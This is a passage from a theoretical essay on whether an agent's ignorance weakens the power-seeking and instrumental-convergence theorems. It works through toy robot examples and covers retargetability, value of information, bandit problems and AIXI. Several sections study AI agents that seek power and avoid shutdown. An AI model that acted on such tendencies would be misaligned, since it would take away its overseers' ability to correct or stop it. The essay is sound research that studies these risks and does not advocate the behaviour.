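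Gallow also proves that if two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each option. If the agent expects the same consequences from both, no desires favour either. A robot that is sure the switch does nothing expects the same tank to fill whether or not it makes the trip. Only a desire about the trip or the switch itself could make it go, and then it would not be going in order to fill a tank. Unawareness is harder to fit into this framework, because Sia has a probability for every world in the collection.

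Besides the earlier theorems' assumptions about the agent's situation, Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects to their assumptions about its goals, such as that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He uses decision trees instead. At some points in a tree the agent chooses a branch, at others chance selects one with a fixed probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy for the whole tree therefore gives a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the outcomes. If 𝓛(t) is the set of lotteries available from a branch t, then an agent with utility function u values reaching t at

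$$u(t) = \max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l),$$

and it takes the branch with the highest value. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney picks u at random, without favouring any outcome over another or ruling out any utility function in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it.

He concludes that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal to some degree. But neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations we can't use convergence to predict what an agent will do without knowing something about its final goals. He expects convergence to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

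In the simplest case, branch t offers every lottery that t′ offers and some others. Then u(t) is at least as high as u(t′) for every utility function, because adding options cannot lower a maximum. But an agent will choose accordingly only if it knows which lotteries are available from each branch, including those that depend on its later choices. As with causal models, one can read the tree objectively or subjectively. An objective reading limits the result to agents that know the tree, while a subjective reading allows the agent's beliefs to be false but makes the result about the power the agent *thinks* it can get.

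### Decision-makers that need not be optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the earlier requirement that the agent be optimal. The theorem might therefore seem to cover ignorant agents, since ignorance can make an agent suboptimal.

Let θ be a setting of the decision procedure, such as the agent's utility function, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in the set X. The procedure is *retargetable* from X to another set Y if there is a swap φ such that, for every θ,

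$$p(X \mid \theta) > p(Y \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(X \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) < p(Y \mid \varphi\cdot\theta).$$

Whenever a setting makes the agent favour X, the same swap produces a setting that makes it favour Y. If n such swaps exist and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings make the agent favour Y as make it favour X.

They illustrate this with a small version of Pac-Man in which the player can be killed by the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. An agent that always picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in four of them. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also avoids the ghost in four, because the worst outcome is a fruit in four. The same tendency holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the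 available outcomes, including choosing at random among good enough outcomes and taking the best of a few random draws. It doesn't hold for a procedure that always picks the ghost, because reassigning the utilities doesn't change its choice.

The panel robot that believes only button A works is maximising expected utility given its beliefs. But the theorem is about the expected utilities of what the options would actually produce, which differ from the ones the robot uses. The robot fills tank A in all 24 orders, so no rearrangement of the rewards sends it to the switch. Its results are like those of the procedure that always picks the ghost. This kind of ignorance removes retargetability, which choosing badly or at random can leave intact.

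In Turner and Tadepalli's examples, even the agents that choose at random know how to bring about what they choose. One of them picks a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that produces it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

### Rooms the learner never reaches

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it seldom gives rewards. They ask whether agents tend to leave the first room. The argument is easy for a planner that maximises the reward of whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. There are vastly more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions put their highest reward outside.

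A planner of this kind could search every sequence of actions, but a learner has to discover what the game contains. They consider a learner that earns a reward at the end of the game for each item it holds, for example 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to leave the first room. They add that if an agent cannot figure out how to leave, rewards outside that room can never affect the policy it learns. Changing the item rewards therefore cannot redirect DQN to another room, so it is not retargetable in this respect.

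They contrast DQN with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If this algorithm's agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent leaves to get the sword, "since we assumed it knows how to do so". That assumption is premise 3, which they state outright for this algorithm. They expect Go-Explore, which explores well and remembers how to return to places it has found, to be more retargetable still. They speculate that learning algorithms in general become more retargetable as they become more impressive.

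DQN is harder to classify than the robots. It learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of the game, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is falsely certain or unaware. Retargetability is also a property of the training process, not of the agent it produces. Still, the example shows that the theorem's condition can fail in an actual algorithm just because the algorithm never finds the way out. Turner and Tadepalli gave a similar explanation in 2022 for why reinforcement learning agents were harmless. They wrote that optimal policies do tend to avoid shutdown, but that agents at the time could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

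*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends retargetability to trained agents that face possible shutdown in a new situation. It considers only goals compatible with the agent's training. The argument swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if it gives enough weight to the future, the swap makes avoiding shutdown the better choice. Here, too, the swap changes what the agent does only if the agent recognises, in the new situation, that it can reach the other state.

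### From incentives to predictions

One defence of the theorems is that they are about incentives. In an Alignment Forum post that shares the paper's title, Turner says the results are informative about the "default incentives" of decision-makers that care about outcomes. On this reading, the panel robots' ignorance is no problem for the theorems, because for most rewards the robots would do better if they reset the switch, whether or not they know it. But this supports only Goal Realization, Thorstad's name for the claim that the means would help. In the same post, Turner also says that the earlier paper on optimal policies strongly makes the different mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. If the agent's goals differ from its training rewards, a result about most rewards may not carry over to its behaviour, even if it knows its environment perfectly.

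Another defence is that the theorems describe the limit that agents approach as they improve. Turner and colleagues point out that research on reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a series of decision procedures converges on one with a given tendency, under mild conditions all the procedures from some point onwards have that tendency too. Their example is value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by successive approximation. If the optimal policies for most rewards avoid shutdown, so should the policies that value iteration produces after a long but finite time.

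Value iteration, however, starts from the transition probabilities. More time improves the calculation but not the model, so a robot whose model has only one working button would press A however long it ran the method. For an agent that has to learn its environment, the conjecture applies only if learning leads to optimal behaviour, and DQN never learned to play Montezuma's Revenge optimally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a superintelligent planner to a strong chess program, whose moves you can't predict even though you can be confident it will beat you. That confidence depends partly on the program having the right rules, since a program written without castling would never castle, however deeply it searched.

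To predict behaviour from one of these theorems, one therefore has to count the outcomes the agent knows how to bring about rather than those actually available. If a step carries no penalty and opens k outcomes the agent knows of, and the agent has one outcome without it, then taking the step is best under a proportion k/(k + 1) of the possible reward orderings. One also needs to know how likely agents are to have this knowledge, and none of the theorems provides an estimate.

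Suppose a fraction q of panel robots know what the switch does and the rest are sure it does nothing. If what a robot knows is independent of which tank it wants, the proportion that pursue the reset as a means is 3q/4. This is a majority only if q is above 2/3. For a step that opens n outcomes, the requirement becomes

$$q > \frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which gets closer to 1/2 as n grows but never falls below it. However many outcomes a step opens, most agents will pursue it as a means only if more than half of them at least suspect what it does.

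In practice, what an agent knows may depend on what it wants. If the robots had a second evening, those that wanted tank D and believed its button already worked would know by then that it didn't. Those that wanted tank A would have had no trouble, and so no reason to look for a switch.

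## When the agent knows something is missing but not what

A panel robot that pressed button D on the first evening and got no water knows by the second evening that something was wrong with its plan. It may even be sure that somebody has to reset a switch somewhere. In that case, it believes that its goal depends on a step it has not taken, which is most of what premise 3 requires, but it does not know which step.

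### Knowing that a step would work and knowing which

Early planning programs did not account for this predicament. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, points out that their designers usually assumed an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform some action that would achieve it. By that standard, the robot can already open the safe. Moore argues that an agent can carry out a plan only if it knows what action the plan describes, and the robot does not know that "dial the combination" describes dialling 471.

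For a simple action, his condition for being able to achieve a result P is

$$\exists x\; K_a\big[\,x = \text{ACT} \;\wedge\; P \text{ would result if } a \text{ did ACT}\,\big] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Can}(a, \text{ACT}, P).$$

Here ACT is a description of an action, and K means that the agent a knows what is in the brackets. The x has to be a *rigid designator*, a term that picks out the same thing in every situation the agent considers possible. "Dialling 471" qualifies, but "dialling the combination" does not, because as far as the robot knows, the combination might be 472. The problem can also arise when nothing is secret. In Moore's other example, a robot that can grip and lift every block on the table could still fail to carry out the command "Move my favorite block back to its original position".

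Logicians express the difference by where they put "there is". If W(x) means that doing x gets the pump running, then

$$K\,\exists x\, W(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\, K\, W(x)$$

mean, respectively, that the robot knows some action works, and that there is a particular action the robot knows to work. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives an example from a game, in which a player knows that she has a winning move but cannot point it out. Its conclusion is that *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy does not guarantee that an agent can carry it out.

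An agent can know that one of its two options will work without knowing which. In *Knowing How to Play*, Herzig and Troquard (2006) imagine a blind agent beside a lamp who can either flip the switch or do nothing. If the lamp is off, flipping the switch will light it, and if the lamp is on, doing nothing will keep it lit. Under ATEL, a logic of strategies, the agent counts as knowing that it has an action that ensures light, even though the right action depends on whether the lamp is already on, which the agent cannot tell. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) had already proposed two modified versions of ATEL after noticing that knowing one has a suitable strategy differs from knowing the strategy. Herzig and Troquard require strategies to be *uniform*, meaning they prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot distinguish. They then let the agent touch the bulb. "Touch the bulb, then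 flip the switch if the lamp is off" is uniform, because after touching the bulb the agent knows whether the lamp is on.

Moore allows for this kind of learning too. An agent need not know every step of its plan at the start, as long as it knows what to do first and knows that it will know what to do at each later stage. An agent that has the combination on a slip of paper can therefore open the safe. In his analysis, an agent can learn from a test, such as dipping litmus paper in a solution, only if it knows the visible result, that the test took place, and how the result depends on the hidden fact. Someone who walks in later and sees red paper on the table doesn't know about the test, so they learn nothing about the solution.

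Resetting a switch and watching the pump is a test of this kind, so a robot that does not know which of several switches matters can try them one after another. This strategy works whichever switch is the right one. *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) counts an agent as knowing how to reach a goal if a single sequence of actions succeeds from every starting state that meets a given condition. *Strategically knowing how* (2017) requires a strategy that the agent knows will reach the goal in finitely many steps. By both standards the robot knows how to get the pump running, since it could reset every switch, but whether it will do so depends on how much it loses in the process.

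### Four switches or six

Suppose that exactly one of n switches needs resetting, and the robot knows this but considers them all equally likely. Each try loses it 3 points and shows at once whether the pump runs. If the robot tries the switches in turn, it will need (n + 1)/2 tries on average, so the search is worth

$$V(n) = 10 - \frac{3(n+1)}{2}.$$

With four switches this is 2.5, so the robot starts trying them. With six it is −0.5, and giving up partway would be even worse. For example, a plan to stop after three failures would have an even chance of getting the pump running but would be worth −2.5. A robot with six switches should therefore do nothing, even though it knows that one of them is necessary.

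Premise 4 of the numbered argument, that the agent judges the step worth taking, is false for this robot. A robot that knew which of the six switches to reset would reset it and earn 7. Ignorance can therefore prevent an agent from taking a necessary step even when the agent is certain that it needs one of a few steps and could take any of them.

A little information is enough to change what the robot does. Searching five switches is worth 1 point, so if a passer-by tells the robot that the sixth switch only works the lights, it will start trying the others. It will also try the others if it has already tried one switch by mistake, because it cannot recover the 3 points it lost and now has only five switches left.

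The four-switch case also shows why considering one possible step at a time can be misleading. Each switch has a 0.25 probability of being the right one, below the 0.3 threshold for making the trip in the original problem, and a single try with no follow-up is worth −0.5. Trying them in turn is worth 2.5, because each failure makes the remaining switches more likely to be right. A long list of candidates doesn't always prevent a search, either. If the robot at the safe lost only a hundredth of a point each time it dialled, it would need about 500 tries on average to find the right code out of 1,000, and would still be about 5 points ahead.

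### What a wiring diagram is worth

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) defines the *value of information* as the expected utility an agent can get with the information minus the expected utility it can get without it. A wiring diagram that shows which switch matters would let the robot go straight to that switch and earn 7. The diagram's value is 7 minus what the robot could expect to earn without it.

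| Number of switches | Trying them in turn | Best the robot can do without the diagram | Value of the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | −6.5 | 0 | 7 |

With six or more switches, the value stays at 7, because a robot without the diagram does nothing, so extra switches cannot make it do worse. It would give up almost 7 points to get the diagram, more than twice what it loses by resetting a switch. Getting the diagram can therefore become an instrumental goal for this robot, whereas a robot that already knows the right switch has no use for it.

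The best-known general result about the value of information is I. J. Good's theorem of 1967, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson did so in a paper of 1931. Suppose an agent can either choose an act a now, or first learn a result e and then choose. The theorem compares the two:

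$$\sum_{e} P(e)\, \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e] \;\;\ge\;\; \max_{a}\, \sum_{e} P(e)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e].$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each possible result, while on the right it must pick one act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has learned the result can still do what it would have done without it. The left side is larger if some possible result would lead the agent to do something better. With six switches, the right side is 0, because without the diagram the robot's best option is to do nothing. The left side is 7, because each of the six things the diagram might show leads the robot to a different switch, which starts the pump.

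*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to agents that learn nothing for certain and only shift their probabilities. For example, an agent might see a smudged diagram that makes the second switch look more likely than the others.

The theorem depends on several conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives the following list, and cites a known failure for each:

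- The acts must not change how likely the various states of the world are.
- The agent must be dynamically consistent, which means that it will later choose as it now plans to. A robot that expects to keep studying the diagram until after dark may do better to leave it closed.
- The agent's prior must be a proper, countably additive probability distribution, which roughly means that its probabilities add up correctly even over infinitely many hypotheses.

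Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, a result the same paper credits to Jack Hirshleifer in 1971. Suppose a guard wants the pump to stay off and will lock the switch room if she sees the robot pick up the diagram. With four switches, the robot would then fall from 2.5 to 0 by taking the diagram, even though nobody charged it for the diagram.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay on the proof and its presuppositions, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the opposite view, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning, as Bayesian lore. Counting the locked door as a cost of picking up the diagram would save the theorem by making "free" harder to satisfy. An agent would then need to know how the guard will react before it could tell whether the theorem applies.

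The freedom to ignore information also matters outside standard decision theory. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judges each policy by its lowest expected value across that range. Free information can have negative value for this agent, but only if the agent has to act on it.

Even when all the conditions hold, both sides of the inequality use the agent's own probabilities. A robot that trusts a misprinted diagram will go to the wrong switch, and the theorem does not rule that out. The agent's probabilities also determine how much it would give up to find out. In the original problem, with one switch and time for one attempt, suppose a manual would reveal whether the switch matters. A robot that gives the link probability p expects 10 − 3p if it can read the manual first, and the larger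 of 7 and 10(1 − p) if it cannot. The manual is therefore worth

$$\text{VOI}(p) = \begin{cases} 7p & \text{if } p \le 0.3,\\ 3(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 0.3. \end{cases}$$

The manual's value is highest at p = 0.3, where the robot is undecided about the trip and the manual is worth 2.1 points. The value falls to 0.07 at p = 0.01 and to zero at p = 0. A robot that is wrongly certain at p = 0 would earn 7 instead of 0 if it read the manual, but it expects no gain from reading, so it has no reason to give up even a hundredth of a point to do so. Good's theorem implies only that the robot has no reason to refuse the manual if reading it loses no points.

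### Buying before one knows what one needs

Ignorance might seem to support the convergence thesis in another way, because an agent that does not know exactly what it will need has a reason to get things that would help with many possible needs. Money and general-purpose tools are such things, and Bostrom's thesis covers both. The bias Gallow describes, towards options that leave more choices for later, gives similar support.

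To test the argument, suppose the pump needs one of four replacement parts, all equally likely, and the robot has to buy something before it finds out which. Each part costs 3 points, and a toolkit that can replace any of the four costs 5.

A robot that knows which part it needs will buy that part, since this leaves it with 7 and the toolkit would leave it with 5. A robot that does not know which of the four parts it needs can expect 10/4 − 3 = −0.5 from buying one. Buying more parts lowers the expected value further, to −2 for all four. The toolkit still leaves it with 5, so it buys the toolkit.

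The example supports the argument, and the result holds across a range of prices. The ignorant robot will buy the toolkit at any price below 10 and the informed robot only below 3, so ignorance changes the decision at prices between 3 and 10. Partial knowledge matters less than one might expect, since at a price of 5 a robot must be more than 80% sure that it needs a particular part before it prefers that part to the toolkit.

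Economists have studied this pattern for a long time. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who first choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. He allows them to prefer a combined set to each of its parts, and shows that one can represent such people as though they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In an example from Ahn and Sarver, someone who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner may prefer to keep both available. If s stands for the possible tastes, the value of a set M has the form

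$$V(M) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, \max_{x \in M}\, U(x, s).$$

In the pump example, s can stand for the part the pump turns out to need. The agent chooses the best item for each possibility, as on the left side of Good's inequality, so a larger set helps only if the agent will know enough to choose well from it. A box of four loose parts is useful to a robot that will find out which one fits, or can try them all. The toolkit works whichever part the pump needs, so the robot doesn't have to find out which one that is.

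Kreps's agents can list the possibilities, as can the robot with four candidate parts. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) traces the preference for flexibility to uncertainty about future preferences that reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". This is closer to the case of the robot with the torn manual, which cannot list what it might need but might still buy a toolkit. If the robot thinks the toolkit can handle the missing step with probability q, the purchase is worth 10q − 5, so q has to be above one half for the purchase to be worthwhile. To judge whether it is, the robot needs some idea of what kind of step is missing, since no toolkit would help if the lost words were "wait for the pressure to drop".

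General-purpose means can also take the place of information. If no toolkit were for sale, the ignorant robot would buy nothing, and a diagram that identified the part would be worth 7. With the toolkit available, the diagram is worth only 2, the difference between 7 and 5. If the robot can get the diagram for less than 2, it will do so and then buy only the part it needs. The argument that ignorance leads agents to general-purpose means therefore applies to agents that cannot easily find out what they need, since those that can will often get something more specific.

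An agent may also choose general-purpose means when it knows exactly what it needs. If two pumps need different parts that cost 6 in total, and a toolkit that fits both pumps costs 5, even a fully informed robot would buy the toolkit.

### Keeping money until the diagram arrives

Money is more flexible than a toolkit, but only until the agent spends it. Suppose the robot has 5 points to spend and is 90% sure that it needs part A. Buying A at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and the toolkit is still worth 5. But if someone will bring a free diagram at noon, the robot can wait and then buy the right part, which is worth 7. Buying part A in the morning is still worthwhile, but it leaves the robot one point worse off on average than waiting.

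Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) about the development of natural areas, which people can postpone but not undo. They showed that if better information may arrive later, an irreversible choice is worth less than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The agent should subtract the value of the chance to use that information, which economists call *quasi-option value*, from the value of the irreversible choice. In the example this value is 1 point, so the robot should buy part A in the morning if the price will rise by more than 1 before noon.

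This gives an agent a reason to keep the resources it has, and perhaps to gather more while it waits, but only if it expects to learn something in time. If the pump has to be running before noon and the robot expects to learn nothing by then, keeping the money won't help. The robot should buy part A, even though the toolkit would be more flexible and the money more flexible still.

A deadline can also stop a search. With four switches and no time limit, trying them in turn has an expected value of 2.5 points. If there is time for only two tries, the robot has an even chance of success, which is worth 5 points on average. It loses 3 points on the first try and, three times out of four, another 3 on the second, for an average loss of 5.25. The expected value is then −0.25, so the robot does nothing.

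Searching for information can lose an agent more points than the information is worth. Suppose the robot has six switches, and the wiring diagram is equally likely to be in any of 12 drawers. The robot loses 1 point for each drawer it opens. It will open 6.5 drawers on average to find a diagram worth 7 points, so the search is just worthwhile. With 20 drawers it would open 10.5 on average, so it does better to leave both the drawers and the switches alone, even though it knows that it needs one of the six switches and that a diagram in the room would show which one.

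All of these calculations require the agent to recognise that it might be missing something. Suppose a robot is certain that the pump needs part A when it actually needs part C. The robot sees no reason to pay 5 for a toolkit when part A costs 3, so it buys part A, expects to end up with 7, and ends up with −3. The toolkit would have left it 8 points better off. Ahn and Sarver study agents like this by comparing people's choices among sets of options with what they later pick from those sets. They characterise the case in which someone completely overlooks a state that then arises. Such an agent may give up an option it later wants.

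## Optimal learners that never try the needed step

The robot that bought part A discovered its mistake only after it had spent its points. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can correct its model, but it can learn what a step does only by trying it or seeing other evidence. Even a good learner may therefore never discover a step it needs, because it can correctly weigh the possible gain from trying the step against the loss and decide never to try it.

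### Giving up a safe income

Suppose a robot keeps a cellar half dry by bailing with a bucket, which earns it 0.5 points a day. An old switch might turn on a pump. The robot assigns probability p to the switch working, and one try will show whether it does. If it works, the robot can use the pump from then on and earn 1 point a day. If it doesn't, the day spent on the switch earns 0. The robot must try the switch to get the cellar fully dry, but not to keep it half dry.

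Theorists call this a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and sees what it pays. Let s be the safe payoff and d the discount factor, so that a point tomorrow counts for d points today. If we multiply all discounted totals by 1 − d, they read as averages per round, and the safe option is worth s. If the agent tries the other option and it pays, the agent stays with it and averages 1. If not, the agent has lost one round and goes back to the safe option, which is worth ds. Trying is the better choice if

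$$p + (1-p)\,ds > s, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{s(1-d)}{1-ds}.$$

The table gives this threshold for a safe payoff of 0.5.

| Discount factor d | Lowest p at which one try is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Patience lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it, because every discount factor below 1 leaves some probabilities too small to act on. A robot with d at 0.9 and p at 0.05 values a try at 0.4775 and bailing at 0.5, so it bails. The robot learns nothing about the switch by bailing, so its p is still 0.05 the next morning and it bails again. It never tries the switch. If the switch works, the robot earns half of what it could have earned for as long as it runs.

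The threshold also depends on the safe payoff, s. If s is 0, the threshold is also 0, and any positive probability is enough to make the robot try. This is true of a robot that cares only about a running pump and has no other use for its time. An agent stays ignorant when it has an acceptable alternative to what it wants.

Noisy results make matters worse, because an agent may give up on a good option after trying it. Suppose that a working switch starts the pump on only 80% of days, while a useless one never does. Writing g for that 0.8, another try is worthwhile only if

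$$p > \frac{s(1-d)}{g\,[\,1-d+d(g-s)\,]},$$

which is about 0.169 for s = 0.5 and d = 0.9. A robot that starts with p at 0.4 will therefore try the switch. If nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers p to about 0.118, and the robot goes back to its bucket for good. When the switch does work, this happens one time in five.

Economists have known about this effect since 1974, when Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* applied the bandit problem to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes Rothschild's question as whether a seller who prices optimally is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. He showed that, in general, a seller who discounts future profits and chooses among finitely many prices is not certain to learn it. Later work by McLennan, by Easley and Kiefer, and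 by Aghion and colleagues found that a wider choice of prices does not remove this problem, which McLennan called *incomplete learning*.

In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a seller stops learning despite making new sales every day. The seller knows that the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a probability of one half, so sales at that price give no information about which line is right. If the seller gives the second line a probability of 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer, the seller will charge exactly 1, and neither the seller's beliefs nor the price will ever change. Expected revenue stays at 0.5 per customer, although the best price would bring in about 0.54 if the first line is right and 0.53 if the second is.

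The loss in this example is small, and Harrison and colleagues found a remedy, which is to modify the seller's rule so that it avoids uninformative prices. They prove that the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the truth, then stays below a fixed bound however many customers arrive. But the seller can avoid the uninformative price only because it knows that one of two particular lines is right.

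### An agent that considers every computable world

These agents consider only a handful of hypotheses, so one might blame their failures on the shortness of the list. *AIXI*, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has about the longest list one could ask for. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, including environments that change over time and ones that contain traps. It gives each environment ν a positive prior weight, typically

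$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where K(ν) is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates ν. Simple environments therefore start with more weight than complicated ones. AIXI forms the weighted mixture of all of them, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture.

No real computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes, but researchers use it as a standard for what a perfect learner and planner would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world it acts in. Apart from that, its model gives every computable possibility a probability above 0. If the pump depends on the switch, at least one of AIXI's hypotheses includes that dependence.

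AIXI's expectations about the results of *its own policy* also converge to the truth, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that this gap prevents AIXI from being *asymptotically optimal*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers, its expected reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. AIXI falls short because at some point it judges that its present routine is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the reward it would lose. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

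Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small case. A Bayesian agent with d at 0.9 has a safe option that pays 0.5. The other option pays 0 until some unknown round i and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest over the possible values of i, with 1/4 on round 0 and less on each later round. Trying the doubtful option in round 0 is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore early in its life. But suppose it tries the option in round 100 and gets 0. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and one more try is worth at most

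$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. If the option starts paying in round 150, the agent won't find out. Greater patience hardly helps here, since with d at 0.99 the bound is still just below 0.5.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the general proof, which works for any prior over all computable environments. It starts with an environment in which staying put gives a reward of 1/2 every round. Exploring leads to a series of rounds with no reward, and the series is longer the later the agent starts exploring. An agent that starts in round t can expect an average reward of at most 1/t.

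Suppose the agent kept setting out forever. Its expectations about its own policy converge to the truth, so the reward it expects when it sets out would approach 0. But this environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, and that hypothesis has never made a false prediction, so its weight has not fallen below its prior weight w. Staying put would earn 1/2 if the hypothesis is true, so the agent can always expect at least w/2 from its best policy. Since the agent follows its best policy, the reward it expects cannot approach 0, so it must stop exploring at some point.

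A second environment can match the first until that point and reward exploration afterwards. The agent has seen the same things in both, so it stops exploring in both. In the second, it forever earns 1/2 less per round than it could.

### The dogmatic prior

Under Orseau's theorem, AIXI may explore a great deal before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that with some priors it never explores at all. For any routine that a computer could carry out, they construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to that routine.

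Let π be the routine, ξ an ordinary AIXI mixture and ε a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction has three steps.

**The mixture.** Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever after, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

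The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory permits. As shares of their total, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or 10/11 and 1/11 when ε is 0.1. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, because ξ includes them all.

As long as the agent follows the routine, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it might observe. Bayes' rule shifts weight between hypotheses only when one predicts the observations better than the other, so the weight of ν is still 10/11 after a million rounds. The agent may learn a lot about its surroundings in that time, but it learns nothing about whether departing from the routine leads to hell.

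**The value of departing.** Since ν and ξ agree about the routine, the agent expects the same value from it under both. If it departs, it gets 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is. Departing is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

With ε at 0.1, the bound is about 0.091, which equals the bandit threshold for d = 0.9 only by coincidence. An agent that keeps expecting 0.2 from its routine will never leave it, even if a reward of 1 per round is one step away.

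Leike and Hutter point out how badly such an agent can do. Suppose it must predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and its routine gets every third bit right. It will keep averaging 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any option with a nonzero expected payoff. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

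The theorem requires the expected value of the routine to stay above ε. A robot that earns 0.2 a day by bailing out its cellar meets this condition. A robot that keeps pressing the start button of a dead pump soon stops meeting it, because it learns that its routine earns nothing. Once it expects less than ε, it has little to lose and may depart from the routine. So this kind of dogma tends to break down when the goal is impossible without the missing step and gives no partial credit. But the theorem does not imply that the agent will go to the switch next.

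Leike and Hutter accept the objection that such a prior is unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory account of which priors are natural. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a *universal Turing machine*, a theoretical computer that can run any program. One could require that the machine behind the prior be able to imitate a standard machine with few extra bits of code, but the dogmatic machine needs only 4 for ε = 0.1. One could also require that the standard machine be able to imitate the machine behind the prior with few extra bits, but the result would then depend on which standard machine was chosen. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a preferred machine by comparing how easily machines imitate one another, and found that this method does not yield one.

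The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts, so it can correct a bad prior, but an agent with a bad prior about what happens outside its routine gets no evidence about it until it leaves the routine.

The complaint is also weaker when the routine yields a high reward. An agent that receives 0.9 a round will stay with its routine if it gives hell a probability of just over 0.1, even if it is sure that leaving would otherwise bring a reward of 1. Someone who has heard that the switch room is dangerous could easily believe that. The extreme prior is needed only to keep an agent in a routine that yields very little reward. And Orseau's result holds for every prior over the computable environments, so a natural prior could delay the end of exploration but not prevent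 it.

### Exploring more than the prior recommends

All these failures come from agents that explore only when they expect to benefit from it. Several researchers have proposed agents that explore more.

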